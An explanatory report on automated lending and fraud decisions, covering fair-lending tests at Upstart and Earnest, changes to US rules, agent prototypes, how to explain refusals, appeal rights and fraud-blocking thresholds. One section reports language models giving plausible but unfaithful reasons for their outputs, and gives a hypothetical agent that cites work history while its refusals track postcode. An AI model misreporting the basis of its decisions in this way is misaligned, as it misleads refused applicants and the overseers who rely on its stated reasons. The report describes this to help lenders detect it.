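- It says nothing about price, so a lender can pass by approving everyone and charging one group more.

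A low ratio also isn't proof of unlawful discrimination, since the groups may differ in ways that affect repayment. In its work on Upstart, Relman Colfax measured the gaps without adjusting for creditworthiness and treated a large one as a reason to search for alternatives. It used a stricter threshold of 0.90 and a test for chance. The alternative with a ratio of 0.86 would therefore pass the four-fifths rule but still call for a further search.

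### The search for a fairer model at Upstart

Upstart runs a platform that uses machine learning to assess and price consumer loans for banks and investors. It reported to its own investors that about 90% of the loans its partners made in 2024 needed no work by Upstart staff between the first request for a rate and the final step. The figure excludes refused applications, so it doesn't show how often a person looks at a refusal.

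In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders' use of education data could penalise people who had attended historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax monitor its model independently and publish reports. Before the tests began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the grouping so that colleges where one racial group made up at least 80% of students came out equal, on average, to the others.

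The monitor, Relman Colfax, found no evidence that any single variable was acting as a proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but it could not test the combinations of variables that the model forms internally. It also found that the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. It then searched for alternative models by dropping different sets of variables and retuning the model's settings. It discusses two of the results in detail, with error figures on a confidential scale.

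| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions were exact. The monitor knew they weren't, because all three models had overestimated defaults on older loans, Model 4 by the least. Model 2 identified borrowers who would default as well as the existing model did. Its extra error therefore seems to come mainly from predicting who would repay early, which costs investors interest but does not harm borrowers.

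The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its own model before the analysis was complete. The monitor and Upstart then disagreed about how accurate an alternative has to be. The average error of Upstart's model varied by about 10 points either way, depending on which loans the monitor used to measure it. The monitor argued that Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it launched the model, so an alternative within the same range should be good enough. Upstart wanted to compare the two models on the same loans and reject an alternative that did measurably worse.

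Upstart's method is better at detecting whether one model predicts better than another, because both models face the same borrowers and much of the luck cancels out. But a difference can be real and still too small to matter. In one of the monitor's experiments, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the years used to build them, and only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. (It was not a clean test, because the monitor had used later data to choose which variables to drop.)

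A drawback of the monitor's range is that it widens the more erratic a lender's current model is, so the lender would have to give up more accuracy. Agreeing in advance on how much profit a lender should forgo for a given improvement would be more direct. But that would not have settled this case, since 3.6% of the partners' profit is neither trivial nor obviously too much.

Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, never agreed on how closely an alternative model must match the original's performance. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor says that Upstart adopted nearly all its other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search for alternatives. It also warns that if alternatives must match the original exactly, lenders will rarely if ever adopt one, and testing may become "window-dressing". The worry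 is fair because developers tune the original model to do as well as possible on the measure the alternative has to match. Upstart maintains that its own approach could substantially reduce approval gaps, but the monitor did not check this.

### US law since July 2026

The monitor's standard was a prediction of what a court would require under disparate-impact law, and the federal part of that law has since changed. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, had referred to an "effects test" for practices that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, proposed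 removing the test. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, it removes the effects test and states that ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will also stop using statistics on disparate impact to look for discrimination under ECOA. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal. The rule also restricts special programmes that let lenders reduce gaps by offering credit to disadvantaged groups. Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for these programmes. Upstart had proposed one during the dispute,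 with lower rates based on an applicant's neighbourhood.

It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. ECOA protects lenders that relied in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later rejects it, so a lender that stops testing for disparate impact may face little risk under that Act. But the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. States can also enforce their own laws.

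Lenders also have a commercial reason to keep testing. If a model overestimates one group's risk, the lender rejects applicants who would have repaid and loses £800 on each.

### Rules and overrides at Earnest

Massachusetts had already acted under its own consumer protection law. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million in a settlement, though it denied the allegations. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the settlement as the latest example of states stepping in as federal enforcement shrank. The settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations in unusual detail, and many concern parts of the lending process other than the model.

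Until September 2017, Earnest's scorecard for refinancing student loans included the average default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. Until June 2023, Earnest also used a "knockout rule" to automatically refuse anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a green card holder. The rule ran before the full application, so Earnest refused these people without considering whether they could repay.

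Earnest's policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any departure from the model. But until 2018, individual underwriters changed both decisions and prices. They might, for example, offer a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. They had no written rules for these exceptions and no set way to record them. According to the state, Earnest later designed a model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce such decisions. A lender that does this turns its underwriters' inconsistent habits into a policy that applies to everyone. It should instead train the model on whether borrowers repaid.

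Earnest also never gave its compliance officer the required written certificates that each new lending criterion met the fair-lending policy. A missing certificate is easy to overlook when a criterion can be used without it. If the software blocked new criteria that lacked a certificate, someone would notice the same day.

The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and knockout rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. Earnest must keep an inventory of the rules, including their thresholds and the dates it used them, and put a named person in charge of it. Staff must be able to report concerns about bias without repercussions. Earnest must also stop using college default rates and college rankings in its models, whereas Upstart kept information about an applicant's college and adjusted it. Earnest was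 settling with a state and Upstart had volunteered for monitoring, so neither outcome shows how the law treats education data in general.

The CFPB's new rule weakens only part of the state's case. The state alleged that using college default rates violated ECOA and therefore Massachusetts law. That argument would be harder to make now. But the state separately alleged that the discrimination was an unfair practice under state law, and that claim doesn't depend on how the CFPB reads ECOA.

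### Agents in the lending process

AI agents are beginning to take over tasks surrounding credit scoring, such as gathering evidence for a reviewer. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes an academic prototype in which a routing agent passes each question to a specialised component. One component runs a conventional machine-learning model that estimates default risk and lists the factors behind it, another searches the lending policy, and a third queries a database with read-only access. The system assembles the results for a human reviewer, who makes the decision. None of the agents can alter the risk estimate, and the reviewer can see which component supplied each piece of evidence. This is a sensible design for a lender that wants agents to assist rather than decide.

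The risk model was trained on loans that the US platform Lending Club issued between 2007 and 2016, and Tiwari tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. It flagged 65% of the borrowers who defaulted, but also 34% of those who repaid. Its accuracy was 65%, whereas approving everybody would have been 84% accurate because most borrowers repay. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a default loses much more than a repaid loan earns. If each repaid loan earned £800 and each default lost £6,000, as in the earlier example, approving everybody would have lost £15.2 million, while following the model would have earned £6.2 million.

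The risk estimates were less reliable. Even after a correction, they differed from actual default rates by 5.9 percentage points on average. The referral band from 9% to 14% is five points wide, so a lender using this model would refer many of the wrong applicants to its reviewers.

The test probably also makes the model look better than it would be at a real lender. The most influential input was the interest rate, which Lending Club had set after assessing the borrower's risk. A lender that uses the model's score to set the interest rate wouldn't have that input when calculating the score. Tiwari also kept only loans that had ended in full repayment or default. Lending Club's loans run for three or five years, so most of those from 2018 were presumably unfinished and therefore excluded, leaving an unusual sample of early repayments and early defaults.

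The evidence on the agents is weaker. The router chose correctly in 43 of 45 cases, and the database component answered all six test questions correctly. By the earlier calculation for trials without failures, six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. Tiwari checked the complete output for only one applicant and did not test whether reviewers made better decisions with it. The study shows that these components can be connected in a controlled way, but not whether a lender would benefit.

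Tiwari tested each component separately, which can miss problems in the whole system. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, September 2026) argues that components which each pass their own checks can discriminate together. The three researchers, from the Spanish bank Santander, simulated 200 credit components and two equally creditworthy groups of applicants. One group had short credit histories, so the components estimated its creditworthiness less precisely, and each component deducted points for uncertainty.

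For example, two applicants might each have an estimated score of 0.60 at a lender that requires 0.40, with an uncertainty of 0.30 for the first and 0.65 for the second. If the components deduct 0.3 times the uncertainty, the scores fall to 0.51 and 0.405, and both applicants pass. At a more cautious setting of 0.5 times the uncertainty, the scores fall to 0.45 and 0.275, and only the first applicant passes.

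In the simulation, a shared signal about losses made all the components more cautious over time, and the gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. Each component passed its check throughout because the check tested only whether the component treated applicants with the same adjusted score alike. When the researchers added a monitor that tracked the overall gap and restricted the most cautious components, the gap stayed at about 5 points.

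The data are synthetic, and the monitor had perfect information about the gap. The researchers say that the size of the effect won't carry over to real lending and that they have not estimated what such a monitor would cost a business. The number of components also matters less in this example than the title suggests. A single component that deducts points for uncertainty would disadvantage the same group, and comparing its approval rates across groups would reveal this. The main fault was that the check tested for consistency instead of examining the outcome, where the harm occurred.

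Testing the whole process matters because small disparities at each step can compound into a large one. Suppose 95% of group A pass the identity check, 90% of those pass the policy rules and 70% of those who remain pass the score, so that 60% get a loan. If group B's pass rate at every step is 0.90 times group A's, each step meets even the Upstart monitor's threshold. But only 44% of group B get a loan, and the overall ratio is 0.9³, or 0.73.

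Agents add steps of this kind, some of which don't look like decisions. If an agent asks people with short credit histories for two extra documents, some will give up, and the lender's records will show that they withdrew. The lender should calculate the ratio across the whole process, from starting an application to receiving the money, and work backwards to find the step that causes any gap. It also needs one person responsible for the overall figure, because the owner of each step can truthfully report that their step passed even when the overall figure fails.

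## Reasons and appeals for refused borrowers

An applicant who fails one of these steps will usually want to know which one and why. When software refuses a loan, the lender has no officer's memo to consult, so it has to work out which facts about the applicant led to the refusal. The law sets the standard for this explanation and determines whether the applicant can dispute it.

### What US lenders must disclose

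ECOA and Regulation B give a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant about the right to request them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. Under Regulation B, as quoted by BankersOnline, it is "insufficient" to give as the reason that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

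The CFPB's official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that accurately describe what the lender considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. It also doesn't have to list every factor, since more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

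A lender must base its reasons for refusing a loan on the step that the applicant failed. If an automatic rule excludes anyone with a past bankruptcy, the lender has to give the bankruptcy as the reason. If the score falls in a middle band and a reviewer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. The lender therefore needs a record of which step led to each refusal, and reviewers have to write down what they relied on.

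The lender also needs to record where each fact came from. A refused borrower's rights over a rental history depend on how the lender obtained it, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If it came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied the report. The lender can't do so if an agent gathers rent payments from three places and keeps only the total.

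In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. The first said that a lender may not use a model so complex that it can't give accurate reasons for a refusal. The second said that ticking the nearest box on the bureau's sample form isn't enough if the box doesn't describe the real reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025. According to the NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, they were among 67 documents withdrawn that day because the bureau no longer wanted to issue guidance of this kind, and the bureau did not question their content in its notice.

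Lenders must still give refused borrowers reasons, because ECOA and Regulation B require it. The bureau's core changes to Regulation B in 2026, as Greenberg Traurig lists them, did not change this duty. A lender whose model is too complex to explain has no better legal defence than it had in 2022, though the regulator may be less interested in enforcing the duty.

The Financial Stability Board suggested in its June draft that firms adopt more explainable AI where feasible or consider "compensating controls". US lenders have less choice than it appears, because closer monitoring may make an opaque model safer but doesn't give a refused applicant a reason.

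### From points to reasons

The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable methods for selecting reasons for refusal from a scorecard. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and rank the factors by how far the applicant fell short. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The table applies both methods to an applicant who scored 150 when the pass mark was 200.

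| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 40 | 50 | 10 | 75 | 35 |
| Card balances | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Time in job | 30 | 42 | 12 | 42 | 12 |
| Recent credit applications | 25 | 33 | 8 | 38 | 13 |
| Length of residence | 35 | 33 | −2 | 33 | −2 |
| Total | 150 | 203 | 53 | 238 | 88 |

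Compared with people who only just passed, this applicant's main problem is card balances, followed by time in the job. Compared with all applicants, the main problem is the repayment record, followed by card balances. Both methods produce the same top four reasons in a different order, so a lender that gives only two reasons would leave out the repayment record if it used the first method.

Both rankings are correct, because they compare the applicant with different people. The first is probably more useful to someone who hopes to reapply, since it shows how they differed from the people who got a loan. The lender should pick one method before launch and use it for everybody, so that staff can't choose whichever produces the less awkward letter.

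### Shapley values for a complex model

A machine-learning model has no points to compare, and the effect of one fact may depend on the others. Suppose a model estimates a 6% risk of default for a reference applicant, and the lender refuses anyone above 11.8%. A second applicant differs in having a missed payment, a debt in collection, and a new job. The new job always adds 4 percentage points to the risk. The missed payment and the collection debt would each add 8 percentage points alone, but together they add only 9, because they largely reflect the same financial trouble. The model therefore estimates this applicant's risk at 19%.

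*Shapley values* divide the 13-point difference among the three facts. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. The lender starts with the reference applicant, changes one fact at a time until it reaches the actual applicant, and notes how much each change adds. It repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. If v is the model's estimate once certain facts have changed, the Shapley value of fact i among n facts is

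φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(facts before i, and i) − v(facts before i)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders. Three facts have six orders. The missed payment comes before the collection debt in three of them and adds 8 points, and comes after it in the other three and adds 1, so its Shapley value is 4.5. The collection debt gets 4.5 by the same reasoning, and the new job gets 4.

A lender could instead ask how far the risk would fall if only one fact were different.

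| Fact | Shapley value | Fall in risk if only this fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 4.5 | 1 |
| Debt in collection | 4.5 | 1 |
| New job | 4 | 4 |

The second method ranks the new job first, but without the new job the risk would still have been 15%, and the lender would still have refused the loan. The applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment and the collection debt, because the risk would have been 10%. Both calculations are correct, but they treat the overlap between the two debts differently. The lender can avoid most of this discrepancy by combining the two debts into a single reason, "repayment record", with a value of 9.

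Shapley values also depend on the reference applicant. For a simple scorecard, they exactly equal the shortfalls in one column of the earlier table when the reference is people just above the pass mark, and those in the other column when it is all applicants. A lender with a complex model can therefore use applicants just inside its cut-off as the reference and argue that it is following the first of the CFPB's methods. The commentary accepts any method with substantially similar results, but similarity is hard to show for a model without points. A lender with a scorecard can rely on the commentary more safely, because ECOA's good-faith protection extends to the bureau's official interpretations, as National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* (2026) explains.

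Changing one fact at a time can also produce impossible applicants, such as someone with a debt in collection who never missed a payment. Some software avoids this by averaging only over realistic combinations of facts, but it may then attribute part of the risk to an input the model ignores, because that input tends to accompany one the model uses. A US lender may not list such an input in its notice, because the commentary forbids naming a factor the lender did not score.

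Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations to evaluate, so software often estimates Shapley values from a sample of input orderings. These estimates can vary slightly from run to run, so the lender should store the reasons with the decision instead of recalculating them when someone complains. A validator can check the reasons by replacing the listed factors in 200 refused applications with typical values. If few of the refusals turn into approvals, the listed factors were probably not the main reasons.

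### Asking a language model why it refused

An AI model's explanation of why it refused an application is weak evidence of the actual cause. The model generates a plausible explanation from the text in its context, including the application and its own decision, without access to a record of the calculation that produced the decision. Reasoning the model wrote before deciding is somewhat better evidence, but it can still omit the deciding factor.

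In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and justified wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. Models have improved greatly since then, but a lender cannot tell by reading a well-written explanation whether it is true.

A lender can test an agent's stated reason for a refusal by changing the application and running it again. Suppose an agent refuses an applicant in 19 of 20 runs and cites a short work history. The lender lengthens the work history, and the agent still refuses in 18 of 20 runs. The lender then restores the original history and changes only the postcode, and the agent refuses in just three of 20. A notice citing work history would have given the applicant a false reason, and the lender would have missed a possible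 case of discrimination.

For consumer loans, letting the agent extract facts from the documents and leaving the decision to a scorecard or a conventional model is safer, because the lender can then calculate the reasons for a refusal. A language model can still write the refusal letter, as long as a run-time check rejects any draft that gives a reason not on the calculated list. The letter should also state the figures the lender used. "Income" is a lawful reason in the United States, but "monthly income of $850" would let an applicant who earns $850 a week see the mistake.

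### Scores and explanations in the European Union

EU law gives more weight to the applicant's ability to dispute the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on individuals, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual never invokes it. Mondaq lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

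Many lenders buy their scores from credit agencies, which raised the question of whether the lender or the agency was making the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a refused borrower asked how the German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. If that had been right, the lender could have explained its decision only by pointing to a score it did not understand, and SCHUFA, which did understand the score, would not have had to explain it.

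The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (ruling reproduced by Michalsons). According to TLT, the evidence was that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The court then sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption allowed such scoring.

"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold, but a lender can measure how much it relies on a score. If it refuses 97% of applicants below a certain score, the score is in effect the decision, even if an employee confirms each refusal. The lender has a much better argument that people decide if it looks at other evidence and then refuses 60% of those applicants.

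The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned what a company must tell the applicant. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company that made the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Giving the customer an algorithm is not enough. datenschutz notizen quotes the judgment as requiring a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

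The court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For the applicant who scored 150, the lender might say, "We would have approved you if your card balances had been below 30% of your limits and you had not applied for other credit in the past six months." If the lower balances raised that factor from 20 to 60 points and the absence of recent applications raised the other from 25 to 40, the total would be 205. This explanation is more useful than a ranking of factors because it shows that both changes were needed. Lower card balances alone would have brought the score to only 190, which is still below the cut-off. The explanation can mislead if the lender later changes its cut-off, so the lender should say that it describes the past decision and does not promise a loan.

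Companies often object that explanations would expose trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that they must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't make a blanket exception to the right of access for trade secrets.

Article 22 doesn't cover a refusal in which a person played a real part. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by treating software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Lenders must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and the software's design must allow them to disregard or reverse its output. A refused applicant can also ask the lender to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides for this. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU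 has delayed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to credit scoring. The delay doesn't affect the two court rulings, which already apply.

### The United Kingdom's lighter rule

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with rules that have been in force since February 2026. A British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to refuse the nurse's £7,000 car loan automatically, unless the decision relies on especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Payments to a clinic or a church can reveal such information, so a lender that scores bank transactions has to consider what its model infers from them.

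The lender must still tell the nurse about the decision, let the nurse respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The new rules treat a decision as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a refusal probably still counts as automated if an employee approves every one in four seconds. UK courts may take the two EU rulings into account but don't have to follow them.

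This is a reasonable way to permit automation that most customers want. But it removes most of the protection that applied before the decision, and the nurse's protection now depends largely on what happens after a complaint.

### An appeal that can reverse a refusal

US federal law entitles refused borrowers to reasons but gives them no general right to have a person reconsider the decision. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) adds that right from 1 January 2027 for decisions that software materially influences. It defines meaningful human review unusually well. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, know the main factors behind the software's output, and "not default to the system output".

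In Colorado, lenders owe refused borrowers a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which weakens the protection. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state adopted detailed rules on 19 November. A company may weigh the cost of a review and the availability of qualified staff against the possible harm to the consumer, but if it declines to conduct one, it must support that decision with specific evidence. A federal court order currently restricts enforcement.

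Suppose a lender refuses a bus driver because its agent read a weekly wage of £850 as monthly pay. The driver should be able to appeal with new evidence, such as bank statements or an employer's letter, and a person should read it. If the lender only runs the same payslip through the same agent, the agent will probably repeat the error. Colorado's law lets consumers correct inaccurate personal data but not scores or predictions, so a lender should recalculate the score after every correction.

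Whoever reviews an appeal should not have taken part in the refusal. National Law Review's *The Statute Was the Threat. The Rule is the Invoice* (2026) describes a similar idea in Colorado's August draft, which called for an independent, trained person who can reverse the system's decision without the system's help.

The *deadline* for deciding an appeal has to suit the loan. The August draft allowed 45 days for a review, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026). A US lender gets less time than that to make the original decision, and a driver who needs a car for work will have borrowed elsewhere by then. Five working days seems feasible for a small loan, since the review takes minutes. If the lender misses the deadline, the case should go to the system's owner, because an undecided appeal leaves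 the borrower without the loan, just as another refusal would.

Finally, the lender should record why each reversal happened. If a document was misread, the lender should fix the cause as it would any other fault. If reviewers keep making exceptions to one policy rule, the credit committee should reconsider the rule. If a reviewer judged the risk differently from the model, the lender should add the case to the training data only once it knows whether the borrower repaid.

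### Whether a right to human review protects borrowers

Lenders and regulators publish very little about how many people ask for a review of an automated refusal, or how many succeed. The closest evidence comes from an appeals scheme that large British banks started for small businesses in 2011, which covered refusals by both people and software. In its first year the banks reversed about 40% of just over 2,000 appeals. The appeals probably came from a small fraction of the businesses that the banks turned away, and businesses with strong cases were presumably more likely to appeal, so 40% is not the error rate for all refusals.

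A high reversal rate can therefore coexist with weak protection. The share of wrongful refusals that appeals correct is

share of wrongly refused applicants who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

A lender might refuse 2,500 people a month, 200 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly refused and 2% of the others appeal, it receives 66 appeals. Its reviewers might reverse 15 of the 20 wrongful refusals and three of the other 46. The lender could then truthfully report that 27% of appeals succeed, even though 185 of the 200 wrongly refused applicants would still have no loan.

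Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 200 applicants, 10% of them appeal, and reviewers correct 75% of the wrongful refusals they see. Perfect reviewers would raise the number of corrected refusals only from 15 to 20. If 30% appealed, the existing reviewers would correct 45. When few people appeal, a clearer refusal letter and an easier appeal form help more than better reviewers do. The people who don't appeal may also have the least time or the weakest command of the language, so a lender should compare appeal rates between groups of customers.

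One appeal can help applicants who never appealed, which is a better argument for the right to human review than the reversal rate. If six of the 15 justified reversals came from a payslip format that the agent had misread for 80 applicants, rerunning the other 74 applications would bring the total corrected to 89. But a right to human review alone does not require the lender to rerun those applications, and a reviewer judged on closing cases quickly has no reason to suggest it.

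Sampling refusals that nobody has challenged would help too. In this example, about seven of every 100 refusals sampled would be wrong, and the lender could write to those people with an offer.

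## Automated fraud decisions

A lender that discovers a wrongful refusal can write to the applicant a month later with an offer, but a later approval doesn't help a driver whose card was wrongly declined at a petrol station, because they needed the fuel at the time.

Fraud software has to produce a decision within a fraction of a second. Fraud is much rarer than default, so most alarms are false. Fraudsters also study the system and adapt to it, whereas few borrowers plan to default. If a bank checks transfers above £1,000 to new payees, fraudsters will soon ask their victims to send £990.

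In many countries, borrowers who are refused credit have a right to know why, but a bank often can't tell customers why it blocked their money. Fraudsters could use an explanation to learn which signals to avoid. Once a bank suspects money laundering, laws against "tipping off" may also forbid it to say anything that would alert the suspect.

### From allowing a payment to closing an account

The table lists a bank's possible responses in order of severity. The last column is a suggestion.

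| Action | Effect on an honest customer | Can the bank undo a mistake? | Who may release the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | None | Rarely, because a thief moves the money within minutes | Not needed |
| Ask for extra proof | A few seconds' trouble | Yes | The customer, by giving the proof |
| Delay | Hours or days of waiting | Yes, except for a missed deadline | An analyst who has contacted the customer |
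| Block | The payment fails | Usually, if the customer can pay again | The customer for small payments, an analyst for large ones |
| Freeze the account | No access to any of the money | The freeze, but not an eviction that results from it | A senior analyst, by a fixed deadline |
| Close the account | The customer needs another bank | Only partly, because other banks may have seen a fraud warning | A manager who took no part in the decision |

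Allowing a payment is the mildest action for the customer but one of the hardest to reverse, so banks need the steps in the middle of the table.

Asking for extra proof of identity works well against a thief who has stolen a card number, but it does little against a fraudster who has talked the customer into paying, because the real customer will supply the code or fingerprint. British regulators call this kind of fraud an *authorised push payment (APP) scam*. A delay and a phone call from an analyst are more useful against these scams.

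Whoever releases a hold should confirm the customer's identity using something a thief doesn't control. For example, a text to the phone number on the account doesn't confirm the customer's identity if a thief changed that number yesterday.

Software may need to freeze an account at 3 a.m. while a thief is emptying it. A freeze on a likely victim's account should end after a day unless a person renews it, so that a backlog at the bank doesn't leave someone without money for weeks. But if the bank suspects that the account is receiving stolen money, the case should go to a senior analyst at the deadline, because a thief could wait for an automatic release. Software should never close an account by itself, since a frozen account rarely needs to be closed urgently.

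### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its software catches 80% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate ones.

true alarms = 80% × 1,000 = 800

false alarms = 0.5% × 999,000 = 4,995

The software wrongly flags one honest payment in 200 as fraud, but only about 14% of the 5,795 alarms are right. If fraud were ten times rarer, fewer than 2% of alarms would be right.

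Catching more fraud hardly changes the share of alarms that are correct. If the software caught 90% of frauds, 15% of its alarms would be correct. That share would be 44% if the software still caught 80% of frauds but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest payments.

The bank's policy for unread fraud alarms affects more customers than its analysts do. A team that can check 1,000 alarms a day reads 17% of the 5,795 alarms and leaves 4,795 unread. If it picks alarms at random, it finds about 138 frauds. It can do better by starting with the alarms where the likely loss is largest. If the software lets all the unread payments through, about 660 frauds succeed (assuming the team picked at random), while blocking them all stops more than 4,100 honest payments.

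At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, a customer who makes 40 payments a month can expect two or three false alarms a year. They are unlikely to be spread evenly across customers. Someone who travels for work or sends money to relatives abroad might have one every month, while another customer has none in five years. A bank should therefore compare false alarm rates between groups of customers, as lenders do with refusals. The Business Times reports that false positives in fraud detection are among the concerns of Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority.

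### When blocking costs less than allowing

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if the bank allows a fraud, and C the cost of blocking an honest payment. Allowing the payment costs pL on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)C. Blocking is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L)

If allowing a fraudulent payment costs £500 and blocking a legitimate one costs £20, the bank should block any payment that is more than 3.8% likely to be fraudulent. If blocking a legitimate payment costs £100, the threshold rises to 16.7%. The £20 might represent a phone call and some annoyance, and the £100 a missed train or a fair chance that the customer changes banks.

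In the earlier example, 14% of the alarms were correct, which is between the two thresholds. Blocking all 5,795 flagged payments would prevent £400,000 of fraud. The wrongful blocks would cost about £100,000 if C is £20, and about £500,000 if C is £100. Whether the software is worth running this way therefore depends on C, which the bank has probably guessed.

The threshold also depends on the size of the payment. With C at £20, it is 29% for a £50 payment and 0.4% for a £5,000 payment. A bank that uses a single threshold for all payments will tend to block too many small ones and too few large ones. But C can also grow with the payment, because blocking a house deposit does more harm than blocking a shoe purchase.

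The thresholds change again if the bank can ask for extra proof instead of blocking a transaction. Suppose asking costs an honest customer the equivalent of £1 in inconvenience and stops 70% of frauds. If the loss from a fraud (L) is £500 and the cost of blocking an honest customer (C) is £20, asking is better than allowing once the probability of fraud passes about 0.3%. Blocking becomes the best choice only above 11%, compared with 3.8% when the bank can only allow or block. A bank that can't ask for proof will therefore block many customers it could have cleared with a text message.

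All of this assumes that five in every 100 payments with a score of 5% are fraudulent. The bank has to check this first, as a validator does for a scorecard.

### Who pays for each mistake

A bank that considers only its own finances will set its blocking threshold using only the costs it bears. If customers bear their own losses from scams, the bank loses almost nothing and has little financial reason to stop the scams. If the bank refunds every victim, it may block too much. Suppose a wrongful block costs £100 in total but only £20 of that falls on the bank, while a fraud costs the bank the full £500. The bank will block a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 3.8%, though the threshold that counts everyone's costs is 16.7%.

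The United Kingdom changed this calculation on 7 October 2024. Payment firms must now refund eligible victims of APP scams up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Firms may deduct up to £100 and can refuse claims from customers who did not take enough care. For a £500 scam, the sending bank's share is £250 before any deduction, so if C is £20, its own threshold is 7.4%. The receiving bank now also has a reason to watch for accounts that collect stolen money.

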